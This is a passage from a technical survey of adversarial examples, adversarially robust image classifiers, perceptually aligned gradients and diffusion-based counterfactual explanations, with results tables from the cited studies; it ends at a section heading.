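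The term targets one of two suspected causes of adversarial examples. In a deep network, the effect of a small change can grow from layer to layer, and penalizing large changes in the activations prevents the search from exploiting this growth. The term doesn't directly prevent the other suspected cause, described in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, where tiny effects add up over many pixels.

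With the perceptual term, the changes gathered on objects. In a photograph of a butterfly among flowers, they mostly covered the butterfly. Elliott and colleagues turned the size of the change at each pixel into a heat map, often with some blurring, and ran standard tests with and without the new term:

| Test | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in drawing a box around the object | 46% | 43% |
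| Classifier's average response as the most changed pixels turn gray (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Classifier's average response as those pixels return to a blurred picture (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Strongest point of the map lies on the object | 81.2% | 85.1% |
| The same for small objects in pictures with a distracting class | 62.9% | 69.0% |

The improvements are consistent but moderate, and the researchers chose some settings using part of the test images. Even without the term, ordinary adversarial changes, once blurred, did considerably better than always choosing the center of the picture, which hits the object 69.6 percent of the time, and only 42.4 percent in the harder pictures. These changes look like noise spread over the whole picture, but they were already concentrated on the object to some extent.

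However, people still couldn't see the changes. Elliott and colleagues concluded that both suspected causes contribute, because slight changes to many pixels can alter the label even when the search can't exploit growth through the layers. The altered butterfly picture still shows a butterfly, so the new label is an error and the picture is adversarial by Freiesleben's definition. The distance partly explains where the changes fall, but correcting it this way didn't produce a picture a person would recognize as the other class.

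### Errors that are true reports

Wachter and colleagues had already allowed for explanations of mistaken answers, since the beliefs that such statements describe "need not reflect reality". In their example, a man considers a woman more trustworthy because she is a Capricorn. "If she weren't a Capricorn, he wouldn't trust her as much" can be a true explanation of his belief, although star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness.

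The same applies to the bus labeled "ostrich". Running the classifier is enough to establish that these small changes altered its answer, but someone has to say what the picture shows to establish that the new answer is wrong. An adversarial example can therefore accurately show what the classifier uses, even if people can't interpret it, as with Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on the classifier for 3s and 7s. Freiesleben suspects that adversarial examples arise partly because classifiers haven't learned the robust concepts that people use. This view follows research from 2019 on non-robust features, patterns that predict the class on real data but that a tiny change can reverse.

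A changed image can also be a poor explanation even when the classifier labels it correctly. If someone replaces the photograph of the bus with one of an ostrich, the classifier will rightly answer "ostrich", but the two pictures differ almost everywhere, so nobody can tell which differences mattered. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, accordingly distinguish faithful counterfactuals, which agree with what the model has learned about the target class, from plausible ones, which resemble real examples of that class. They point out that even a model highly vulnerable to adversarial examples can have plausible counterfactuals. Someone who saw only those counterfactuals would not learn of the vulnerability.

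## Robust classifiers and readable gradients from 2018

Elliott and colleagues changed how the search measures distance, but people still couldn't see what had changed in the picture. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) changed the classifier instead. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, they trained classifiers to resist small adversarial changes, then followed the classifiers' gradients much further than an attacker needs to. The photographs turned into recognizable pictures of other classes, even though the search used no image prior. To explain this, researchers first had to work out what adversarial changes consist of.

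### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L(x, y; θ) small on average, where x is an image and y its label. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has changed each image in the worst permitted way:

minimize over θ the average of [maximum over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)].

Δ is the set of permitted changes, usually all those with an L2 or L-infinity size of at most ε. Researchers call this a min-max problem because the minimization contains a maximization. In practice, the program alternates between the two. It first holds the weights fixed and attacks each image with projected gradient descent. Then it holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. Training takes much longer this way because every adjustment needs a new attack.

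In the four-pixel example, the absolute weights add up to 3.5, so an L-infinity attack with an ε of 0.1 can cut the classifier's lead for B by 0.35, from 0.5 to 0.15. Each weight adds to the amount an attack can cut, and Tsipras and colleagues estimate that a pixel is worth using only if its correlation with the label exceeds about ε. When they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels almost uncorrelated with the label, while adversarial training used only the pixels above the threshold. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2014, when adversarial training made their network's weights more localized.

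### Perturbations that look like another class

Tsipras and colleagues trained deep networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges many of ImageNet's animal classes into a few broad ones such as "dog" and "insect". They first displayed the input gradients, with no processing except scaling and clipping. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other parts of the picture that people would consider relevant.

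They then ran projected gradient descent from test photographs with a much larger limit than in training. On Restricted ImageNet, they trained with an L2 limit of 1 and searched up to a distance of 40. For a 224-by-224-pixel color image, that distance means a typical change of about 0.1 per color value, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a standard network, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original, but with a robust network it often looked like an example of another class. Blending the original with the result in varying proportions gave a smooth and fairly plausible transition between the two classes.

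The group's explanation is that the network learns in training to ignore the changes in Δ, which people don't notice either, and so becomes a little more like human vision. That makes the result plausible, but it doesn't explain why the gradient should contain recognizable ears or wings. The evidence consisted of pictures that the researchers judged by eye, and they called these experiments exploratory.

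Such a picture is no longer an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition if people agree with the new label. Tsipras and colleagues similarly argue that changes this large can alter what an image shows, so no classifier could learn to ignore them all during training.

### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

The adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unaltered images. Tsipras and colleagues built a simple model in which such a loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1, and one input equals y 95 percent of the time. Each of the other d inputs is a tiny multiple of the label, ηy, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

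Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of any one weak input matches the label only about 51 percent of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. The expected average is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign matches the label about 99.9 percent of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the weak inputs rather than the strong one.

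Suppose an attacker shifts every input by 0.06. The average moves from 0.03 to −0.03 and gives the wrong class about 99.9 percent of the time. The strong input only moves from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses it alone keeps its accuracy of 95 percent. The group proved that no classifier in this example can be both highly accurate on unaltered data and robust to the attack. A classifier that is right at least 99 percent of the time on unaltered data can be right at most 19 percent of the time under attack, and one that reaches 96 percent can keep at most 76 percent. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict comes from the distribution of the data.

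### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real photographs contain patterns that work like the weak inputs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With labels of +1 and −1, they distinguish features as follows:

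| Kind of feature | Condition |
|---|---|
| ρ-useful | The average of y·f(x) is at least ρ, where ρ is above zero |
| γ-robustly useful | The average of [minimum over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ)] is at least γ, where γ is above zero |
| Useful and non-robust | Useful, but its average under attack is below zero |

Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.4 for two features, one measuring furriness and the other a fine texture. If an attacker can lower the furriness average by 0.1, it is still 0.3, so furriness is robustly useful. If the attacker can lower the texture average by 0.7, it becomes −0.3, and the feature then tends to predict the wrong class. Ordinary training favors both features equally because it measures only how well they predict the label on unaltered images. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples arise because classifiers have learned patterns that do predict the class.

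Goh (2019) replied in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looking for such patterns among linear features, which are weighted sums of pixels. An L2 change of size ε can move a linear feature by ε divided by the standard deviation of the photographs in that direction. Photographs vary little in their finest patterns, so a small change to those patterns moves the feature far relative to its normal variation across photographs. Among CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and trucks, the fine patterns were less robust than the broad ones, but each was also less useful. Goh found a useful, non-robust feature only by combining many fine patterns, much as the average of 10,000 weak inputs is useful.

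Goh also found a flaw in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though its fragile part predicts nothing. The claim that adversarial changes carry information about classes therefore depends on two experiments, because the definition alone can't establish it.

### A training set without non-robust features

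Nobody has a list of non-robust features, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust classifier to filter them out. For each CIFAR-10 training photograph x, they picked another training photograph at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the robust classifier's next-to-last layer. They then gave the changed photograph x's label. This method resembles feature visualization, but it matches a whole layer's activations instead of maximizing a single activation.

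The features the robust classifier uses now agree with the label. Other features should mostly stay as they were in the random photograph, so they are unrelated to the label. For comparison, the group made a second set the same way, but with a standard classifier as the filter. Its images still looked mostly like the random photographs, so their labels seemed wrong to people.

The group then trained new classifiers in the ordinary way on each set. They tested them on the original test photographs, both unaltered and under L2 attacks:

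| Training | Unaltered photographs | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered by the robust classifier | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered by the standard classifier | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

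The third row shows that ordinary training can produce a fairly robust classifier if the training images contain mainly robust features. Adversarial vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on how networks learn. The fourth row is more surprising because a classifier reached 87.68 percent accuracy on real photographs after training only on images whose labels looked wrong to people. Networks with a different design from the filter gave the same results, so the images don't merely encode the filter's weights.

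The filter was imperfect, though. The new classifier was much less robust than the one used to make its training images, partly because those images differ from real photographs.

### A training set with the wrong labels

In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used ordinary adversarial examples. They changed each training photograph slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a target class t, limiting the L2 size of the change to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger images of Restricted ImageNet. They then labeled the altered photograph t. For example, a photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might be labeled "frog".

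They chose the target in two ways. In the random-label set, t was any class with equal chance. In the shifted-label set, every class moved to the next one on the list, so all the dogs became "frogs" and all the cats became "deer". They trained new networks from scratch on each set and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
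| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is the clearer test because its classes are equally common, so guessing gives 10 percent accuracy. More than half of the ImageNet classes that make up Restricted ImageNet are dogs, so its chance accuracy is harder to judge.

The network trained on the shifted-label set scored 43.7 percent on unaltered test photographs. If it had learned to recognize the visible animals, it would have called every dog in the test set a frog and scored close to zero. If the adversarial changes were quirks of the first network, with no counterpart in real photographs, learning them would have left the new network no better than chance. The pattern that pushes an image towards "frog" must therefore also be present in real photographs of frogs.

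The visible animal predicted the label perfectly in this training set, yet the new network still learned a good deal from the faint patterns. This result also answers Goh's objection to the definition. Attacking one of Goh's mixed features would flip only its useless part. The useful part would still match the real animal, and a network that associated it with the wrong label would fail on the test set.

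The result also suggests why adversarial examples fool networks they weren't made for. Networks trained on similar photographs probably learn similar non-robust features, so changing those features affects them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on a shifted-label set. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from this set. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed such transfer to the networks' shared near-linearity. The two explanations are compatible, since a nearly linear network can easily add up many weak patterns.

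### Replies in *Distill*

In August 2019, *Distill* published several comments on the paper, with replies from its writers. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether some visible cues had leaked into the training sets. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, half the images labeled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages zero among them before the attack. The attack pushes them all towards "cat" and raises the average to 0.1, a faint but real cue. With shifted labels, if all the images labeled "cat" are dogs, the feature averages −0.9 after the attack and still indicates "dog".

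To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten robust features. On the random-label set, it reached 23.5 percent accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs, so part of that set's result may come from visible cues. On the shifted-label set, it reached 6.81 percent, which is worse than guessing, so that set's result is stronger evidence even though it is lower.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images have no adversarial changes. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, to a test accuracy of 63.1 percent, and had it label all 50,000 training photographs. A new network trained only on the 18,768 photographs that the first had labeled wrongly, with those wrong labels, reached 49.7 percent on the test set. Wallace also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, so that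 a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained on those pictures and labels recognized 91.04 percent of real handwritten digits.

Wallace reads both this and the shifted-label experiment as distillation, in which one network passes on what it has learned to another through its outputs. For example, if a network labels a horse on grass "frog" because frog pictures are often green, a second network can learn the link between green and "frog" from that mistake. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts this description but argues that it supports the group's claim. It reasons that a network can pass on useful features only if it has some, and that adversarial changes can transmit those features only if they alter them.

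### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial examples that contain no such information. An ordinary attack on a classifier f follows the gradient that lowers f's loss for the target class, which may well add real features of that class. In Nakkiran's example, an attack that gets a dog classified as a plane might make the picture bluer, since planes often appear against the sky.

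To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks from different random starting weights and minimized

L(f, x, target class) + average over the ten networks of L(fᵢ, x, true class).

The second term keeps the other networks' answers correct. If a change adds real evidence for "plane", those networks will probably notice it too, so the search has to find changes that affect only f. Nakkiran attacked CIFAR-10 photographs with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and repeated the shifted-label experiment:

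| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gets the same wrong answer from a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on the shifted-label set, by correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy of that network, by shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new attack fools the network it targets as well as the ordinary attack does, but it fools hardly any other network. A network trained on the resulting images learns to match the visible animal with its wrong label, as a person would. Invisible changes can therefore flip a classifier's answer without carrying any information about the target class. The table also shows that the original effect was somewhat weak. Even with the ordinary attack, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, although L2 attacks gave the opposite result.

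Nakkiran also described a task in which the images are entirely black or white with slight noise, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, so the data did not make fragility unavoidable. A deep network trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, gave different answers for almost all test images after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust early in training, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

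Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the other causes would not be enough. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks and that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about the true classes, as one would expect if shared features cause transfer. That failure to learn weakens a broad version of Wallace's reading too, because the labels in Nakkiran's training set also agreed with the first network's answers.

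The exchange affects how one should interpret an adversarial example as an explanation. The change to the image may contain patterns that really distinguish frogs from dogs, or it may reflect a peculiarity of one trained network. A person can't tell which by looking at a single altered photograph, but testing it on independently trained networks gives some indication.

### One search for all three methods

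With a robust classifier, the noise largely disappears and the methods produce similar pictures. *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training* (Boychev, 2023) describes a feature visualization procedure that the MIT group introduced in 2019. The procedure starts from random noise or any photograph and raises one activation in the next-to-last layer by gradient ascent, without a blur, a learned generator or any other image prior.

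To make an image of a whole class, the program first draws a blurry starting picture from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to photographs of the class, then raises the class's score. If it starts from a photograph of something else, the same ascent adds features of the target class, and a comparison with the original shows the contrast:

| Gradient ascent | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
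|---|---|---|
| From noise, towards a unit or class | Mostly noise, unless the search uses a prior | A readable picture |
| From a photograph, with a small limit | An adversarial example | Often no change of label |
| From a photograph, with a large limit | A grainy copy of the photograph | A picture with visible features of the target class |

The search behind the last row goes far beyond the closest image with another label, so the result isn't quite a counterfactual explanation in Wachter and colleagues' sense. If the search stopped at the boundary, it could still return an adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 90.83 percent of unaltered photographs but only 70.90 percent under attack. About a fifth of the photographs therefore changed to a wrong label within an L2 distance of 0.5, which is typically two or three brightness steps per color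 value. A robust classifier gives readable contrasts mainly because following its gradient a long way still produces something recognizable.

### Do all robust classifiers have readable gradients?

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, gave the phenomenon its usual name, perceptually aligned gradients. A classifier has them if following its gradients towards a class makes an image look more like that class to people. This property might have been an artifact of adversarial training, so they tested another way of making classifiers robust.

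Randomized smoothing replaces a network's scores at an image with their average over many noisy copies:

smoothed score(x) = average of f(x + noise).

Patterns that small changes easily disrupt have little influence on this average. The method also gives a mathematical guarantee that the answer stays the same within a certain L2 distance of the input, which adversarial training doesn't provide for large networks.

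Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network with noise of standard deviation 0.5. To move an image toward a target class, they averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step and let the image move up to an L2 distance of 40. The results resembled the target classes, as they do with adversarial training. More noise tended to produce one coherent object, while less noise scattered features of the object across the picture. Even the better images often lacked overall coherence, and one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes.

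Averaging over noise resembles the way Olah and colleagues shift and rotate the image before each step. Both methods keep the parts of the gradient that survive small disturbances. But Olah and colleagues disturb the image only during the search and leave the classifier unchanged. Smoothing uses the average as the classifier, so the readable gradient comes from the same system that makes the predictions.

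### Why the gradients become readable

Kaur and colleagues didn't explain the connection. Ilyas and colleagues had proposed an account based on two classes of normally distributed examples. In this setting, the most accurate classifier divides the difference between the classes in each direction by the variance in that direction. Its gradient is therefore large in directions where the data vary little, even if the classes hardly differ there.

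Suppose two classes differ by 1 in overall shape and by 0.1 in some fine pattern, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The gradient is proportional to (1, 10), which points almost entirely towards the fine pattern and lies 79 degrees from the line between the two class averages. Robust training acts roughly as if the data varied more in every direction. If we add 1 to both variances, the gradient becomes about (0.50, 0.10), which is 5.5 degrees from that line. Following this gradient now moves an example of one class towards a typical example of the other.

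This fits Goh's finding that fine patterns vary little in photographs. But deep networks aren't linear, and photographs aren't normally distributed. Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem establishes only that the worst possible angle improves.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, instead split the gradient at an image into a part along the data manifold, which leads to other realistic images, and a part that leads off it. They proved that, for very small noise, the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length equals the share of the classifier's sensitivity that comes from off-manifold noise. If the part along the manifold has length 3 and the part off it has length 4, that share is 16/25, or 64 percent. Reducing the 4 to 1 lowers the share to 10 percent, and following the gradient then keeps the image much closer to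 realistic ones.

Robust training penalizes sensitivity in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues give a reason why it should reduce the off-manifold part most. The classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the training images apart, while it can ignore directions that lead off the manifold without doing worse on those images.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 largely agreed with this. They used an autoencoder to estimate which directions lie along the manifold, and found that standard networks were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, both fell and accuracy dropped sharply.

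The gradients were most readable at an intermediate strength of robust training. The researchers measured readability by comparing each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from images, would change the picture. They made the comparison with a measure based on AlexNet's activations, which matches human judgments of similarity fairly well but captures readability only indirectly. They acknowledge that they haven't rigorously proved that robust training makes networks less sensitive off the manifold.

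On this account, the best possible classifier would respond only to the parts of an image that are relevant to its class. When the group added the letter "A" to images of digits as a distraction, a robust network was relatively less sensitive to noise on the letter than a standard network. But in a data set with many classes, the background may also help predict the label. A perfect classifier's gradient would then highlight the background too, and might explain little to a person.

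This seems to conflict with the shifted-label experiment, because adversarial changes that simply leave the manifold should contain nothing that real frogs share. Nakkiran's description could reconcile the two by dividing an ordinary attack into real features along the manifold and an arbitrary part off it. Robust training may suppress both parts, and suppressing the real features would reduce accuracy. This is still a conjecture, since an autoencoder that compresses images can also miss faint patterns that predict the class. From 2022, other researchers explored superposition as another possible cause of adversarial vulnerability.

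### Training for readable gradients directly

If robustness makes gradients readable, do readable gradients also make a classifier robust? Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks to have readable gradients without showing them a single adversarial example. They added a term to the ordinary loss:

loss = classification error + λ · sum over classes t of [1 − cosine similarity(gradient of the score for t, desired gradient for t)].

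Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths. This matters because other researchers had suggested that shortening the gradients is enough to make a network more robust.

The difficulty is to decide what the desired gradient should be. The simplest versions point from the training image towards another image, such as the average photograph of class t. A more principled version uses a diffusion model and the rule

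gradient of log p(t|x) = gradient of log p(x|t) − gradient of log p(x).

The diffusion model estimates both terms on the right. One makes the image more typical of class t, and the other makes it more typical of images in general. Their difference keeps only what is specific to the class. On CIFAR-10, a network of a common design gave these results:

| Training | Unaltered photographs | L2 attack, ε = 0.5 | L-infinity attack, ε = 8/255 |
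|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, with L2 changes | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |

Even the crude class average brought substantial robustness, and a larger λ made the networks more robust and their gradients more readable. Ganz and colleagues conclude that each property leads to the other. Both could also result from a single cause, such as the networks relying on broad patterns instead of fine ones, since every version of the desired gradient points towards broad patterns. The researchers judged readability by eye, so the experiment can't show how readable a gradient must be for a given amount of robustness.

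### The cost in accuracy

Readable gradients usually come with more errors on ordinary photographs. The next table compares networks with and without adversarial training and gives the robust network's accuracy under the kind of attack it trained against:

| Data and limit | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, under attack | Source |
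|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, L-infinity 0.3 | 99.31% | 97.37% | 89.92% | Tsipras and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 69.92% | Tsipras and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 41.93% | Tsipras and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.25% | 90.83% | 70.90% | Ilyas and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, L2 0.5 | 74.36% | 58.05% | 30.51% | Ganz and colleagues |
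| STL, L2 0.5 | 82.60% | 54.99% | 46.04% | Ganz and colleagues |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and STL has only 5,000 training photographs. The loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs grows with the size of the changes that the network has to resist. Mixing unaltered photographs into the training reduces this loss a little. With changes limited to 8/255, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 79.57 to 84.72 percent but lowered accuracy under attack from 41.93 to 37.56 percent.

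Making a classifier robust doesn't always lower its accuracy, however. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve accuracy when there are few training images, most clearly for digits, although the STL result shows that this doesn't always happen. Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds only the accurate, fragile one. Ganz and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, from scratch on CIFAR-10. Their gradient term raised its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 80.51 to 85.75 percent and its accuracy under L2 attack from 0.87 to 61.02 percent. They suspect the term kept a very flexible network from fitting a small data set too closely.

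### Which classifier the pictures explain

Suppose a hospital uses a standard classifier to read scans and trains a robust one on the same scans to explain the standard classifier's answers. The robust classifier's pictures might show a shadow on a lung, while the standard classifier relies mostly on a texture too faint for people to see. The pictures would be readable and would accurately describe the robust classifier, but they wouldn't explain the standard classifier's answers.

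Ilyas and colleagues' results show how large this gap can be. An L2 change of 0.5 reduced their standard classifier's accuracy to zero, while their robust classifier was still right 70.90 percent of the time. In the shifted-label experiment, a classifier reached 43.7 percent accuracy using patterns that people can't see, even though every visible cue was misleading. A robust classifier learns to ignore such patterns, so its pictures can't reveal whether a standard classifier uses them.

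The group extends the argument to image priors. They think that using priors to make a standard classifier's pictures readable hides predictive features. As long as a classifier relies on non-robust features, they write, we can't expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". They based this claim on their experiments with training data and didn't test any explanation method. Those experiments show that standard classifiers can learn non-robust features, but not how much a particular answer depends on them.

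A hospital could avoid the mismatch by using the robust classifier for the scans as well, if it can accept the extra errors. Otherwise it needs a method that works on the standard classifier, such as the searches with image generators that other groups developed from 2020.

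## Realistic images with the help of image generators, 2020 to 2026

A hospital can keep its standard classifier and limit the search to realistic images. Nguyen and others did this for feature visualization in 2016 by searching through the codes of an image generator. From 2020, several groups made counterfactuals in a similar way, at first mostly with GANs and later with diffusion models. The pictures became much more realistic, but it became harder to tell whether a change in a picture came from the classifier or the generator.

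GANs had practical drawbacks for this purpose. A GAN generates an image from a code, so a program first has to find a code for the photograph, and the result lacks any detail the code doesn't capture. C3LT, a GAN-based method from 2022, also needs a separate model for each pair of classes. In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) calculate that ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 499,500 models.

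### Steering a diffusion model

To train a diffusion model to remove noise, a program mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε.

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t rises, so the image gradually disappears in the noise. The network receives xₜ and learns to predict ε. To create a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps, until an image resembling a training photograph remains.

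The predicted noise also has a second use. With its sign reversed and its size adjusted, it estimates the gradient of log p(xₜ), the direction that makes the image more typical. Adding a classifier's gradient of log p(y|xₜ) gives the direction that makes the image more typical of class y. Plug and Play Generative Networks had followed the same two gradients. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write the rule for diffusion models, called classifier guidance, as

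guided noise = predicted noise − √(1 − aₜ) · gradient of log p(y|xₜ).

For example, a pixel with a clean value of 0.5, noise of 1 and aₜ = 0.64 has a noisy value of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, its estimate of the clean value is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9)/0.8, or about 0.58. If the classifier's gradient at this pixel is 0.5, the guided noise is 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 and the estimate rises to 0.8. In later steps the network predicts the noise again and tends to remove the extra brightness if it doesn't fit the surrounding pixels.

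To make a counterfactual, the program starts from the photograph with some noise added, instead of from pure noise. The noise hides details that the guided steps can then replace, but leaves the broad layout visible.

An ordinary classifier has learned only from clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. DiME, a method from 2022, therefore removes all the noise at every step before applying the classifier. According to Oueslati and colleagues, this takes about 1,800 steps for one counterfactual. Its successor FastDiME gives the classifier a one-step estimate like the 0.58 above. It runs about twenty times faster, but the estimates are less accurate, and so are the gradients.

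### Guidance within a cone

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (DVCE), by Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), adds noise to the photograph up to an intermediate step and then removes it in a single run. At each step of the removal, it shifts the image to raise the probability of the target class and to reduce the distance from the original photograph. Two settings control how strong each shift is.

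A standard classifier's gradient may still point toward patterns that people can't see, so DVCE also uses the readable gradient of a robust classifier. If the robust gradient lies outside a cone around the standard one, DVCE projects it onto the cone. For example, if the cone reaches 30 degrees from the standard gradient and the robust gradient lies 70 degrees away, the projection turns the robust gradient by 40 degrees, to the edge of the cone, and shortens it to 77 percent of its length. A small step in the new direction still raises the standard classifier's score for the target class, and this direction is as close to the robust gradient as the cone allows.

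This brings back part of the mismatch between the classifier being explained and the one used to make the pictures. An image has many thousands of dimensions, so many directions lie within 30 degrees of any gradient, and the robust classifier determines which of them DVCE follows. The resulting picture shows a change that shifts the standard classifier's output, though perhaps not the change that shifts it most.

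The two directions also have to be balanced carefully. Oueslati and colleagues added smiles to portraits with a version of DVCE that works on compressed images. As they strengthened the classifier's direction, the teeth began to glow and white patches spread over the faces.

### An attack through a denoiser

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (ACE; Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) starts from an adversarial attack. The method adds some noise to the current image, removes it with a diffusion model, and gives the cleaned image to the classifier. It then follows the gradient back through the diffusion model to the pixels of the current image, with an L1 or L2 penalty on the distance from the photograph.

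Adding and removing noise would mostly erase an ordinary adversarial pattern, so such a pattern can't raise the score much. The changes that survive are usually ones that could occur in a photograph, such as raised corners of the mouth. The diffusion model thus replaces the penalty for unnatural images in the shared template from the first section.

In a second stage, ACE compares the attacked image with the original photograph and marks the regions that changed most. Another diffusion pass redraws those regions and restores the photograph everywhere else, which removes small changes that the attack scattered there.

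The attack targets the diffusion model and the classifier together. Like Kaur and colleagues' smoothed classifiers, this combination probably ignores some patterns that the classifier alone would respond to. The finished image therefore also has to change the prediction of the classifier alone, and it sometimes fails to. In a comparison in *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), ACE with the L1 penalty changed the classifier's prediction about smiling in 97.6 percent of portraits and about age in 96.2 percent. With the L2 penalty, the rates were 84.3 and 77.5 percent.

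### A fixed amount of noise

Zeng and colleagues' method, FiRe, keeps the noise level constant. When noise falls from step to step, the early steps can change almost anything, including the background, and the late steps can change very little. FiRe mixes 60 percent photograph with 40 percent noise and modifies the mixture for up to 15 rounds. In each round, a network predicts the clean image in one step, and the classifier evaluates that prediction.

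FiRe also uses the classifier's gradient to determine where it may edit. It finds the pixels with the largest gradient entries, keeps the largest connected patch of them and widens it slightly. Changes can build up in the noisy mixture wherever a patch was marked in any round, but the visible image shows new content only in the latest patch and the original photograph everywhere else.

The size of each change depends on how far the search still has to go. If p is the probability of the target class, the step in round k, counting from 0, is

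base step × k/14 × (0.85 − p)/0.85,

apart from a fixed small step at the start. In round 7, a probability of 0.17 gives 40 percent of the base step and a probability of 0.68 gives 10 percent. The search stops when p reaches 0.85.

To measure realism, most of these papers use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images in the activations of a trained network. A lower value means that the sets are more alike. Zeng and colleagues built up their method piece by piece on a test that changed smiles in portraits:

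| Version | Labels changed | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One guided step | 41.6% | 27.36 |
| 15 steps with falling noise | 90.3% | 31.49 |
| 15 steps with constant noise | 95.2% | 19.13 |
| Constant noise and limits on where to edit | 99.9% | 3.97 |
| Full method, with adjusted steps and early stopping | 99.9% | 1.98 |

Most of the improvement in realism came from restricting the edited region, which left more of the original photograph in place. The amount of noise also mattered. FiRe changed only 87.3 percent of the labels with 20 percent noise and nearly all of them with 80 percent, but the higher noise level raised the FID to 12.6.

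### Learning the path between classes

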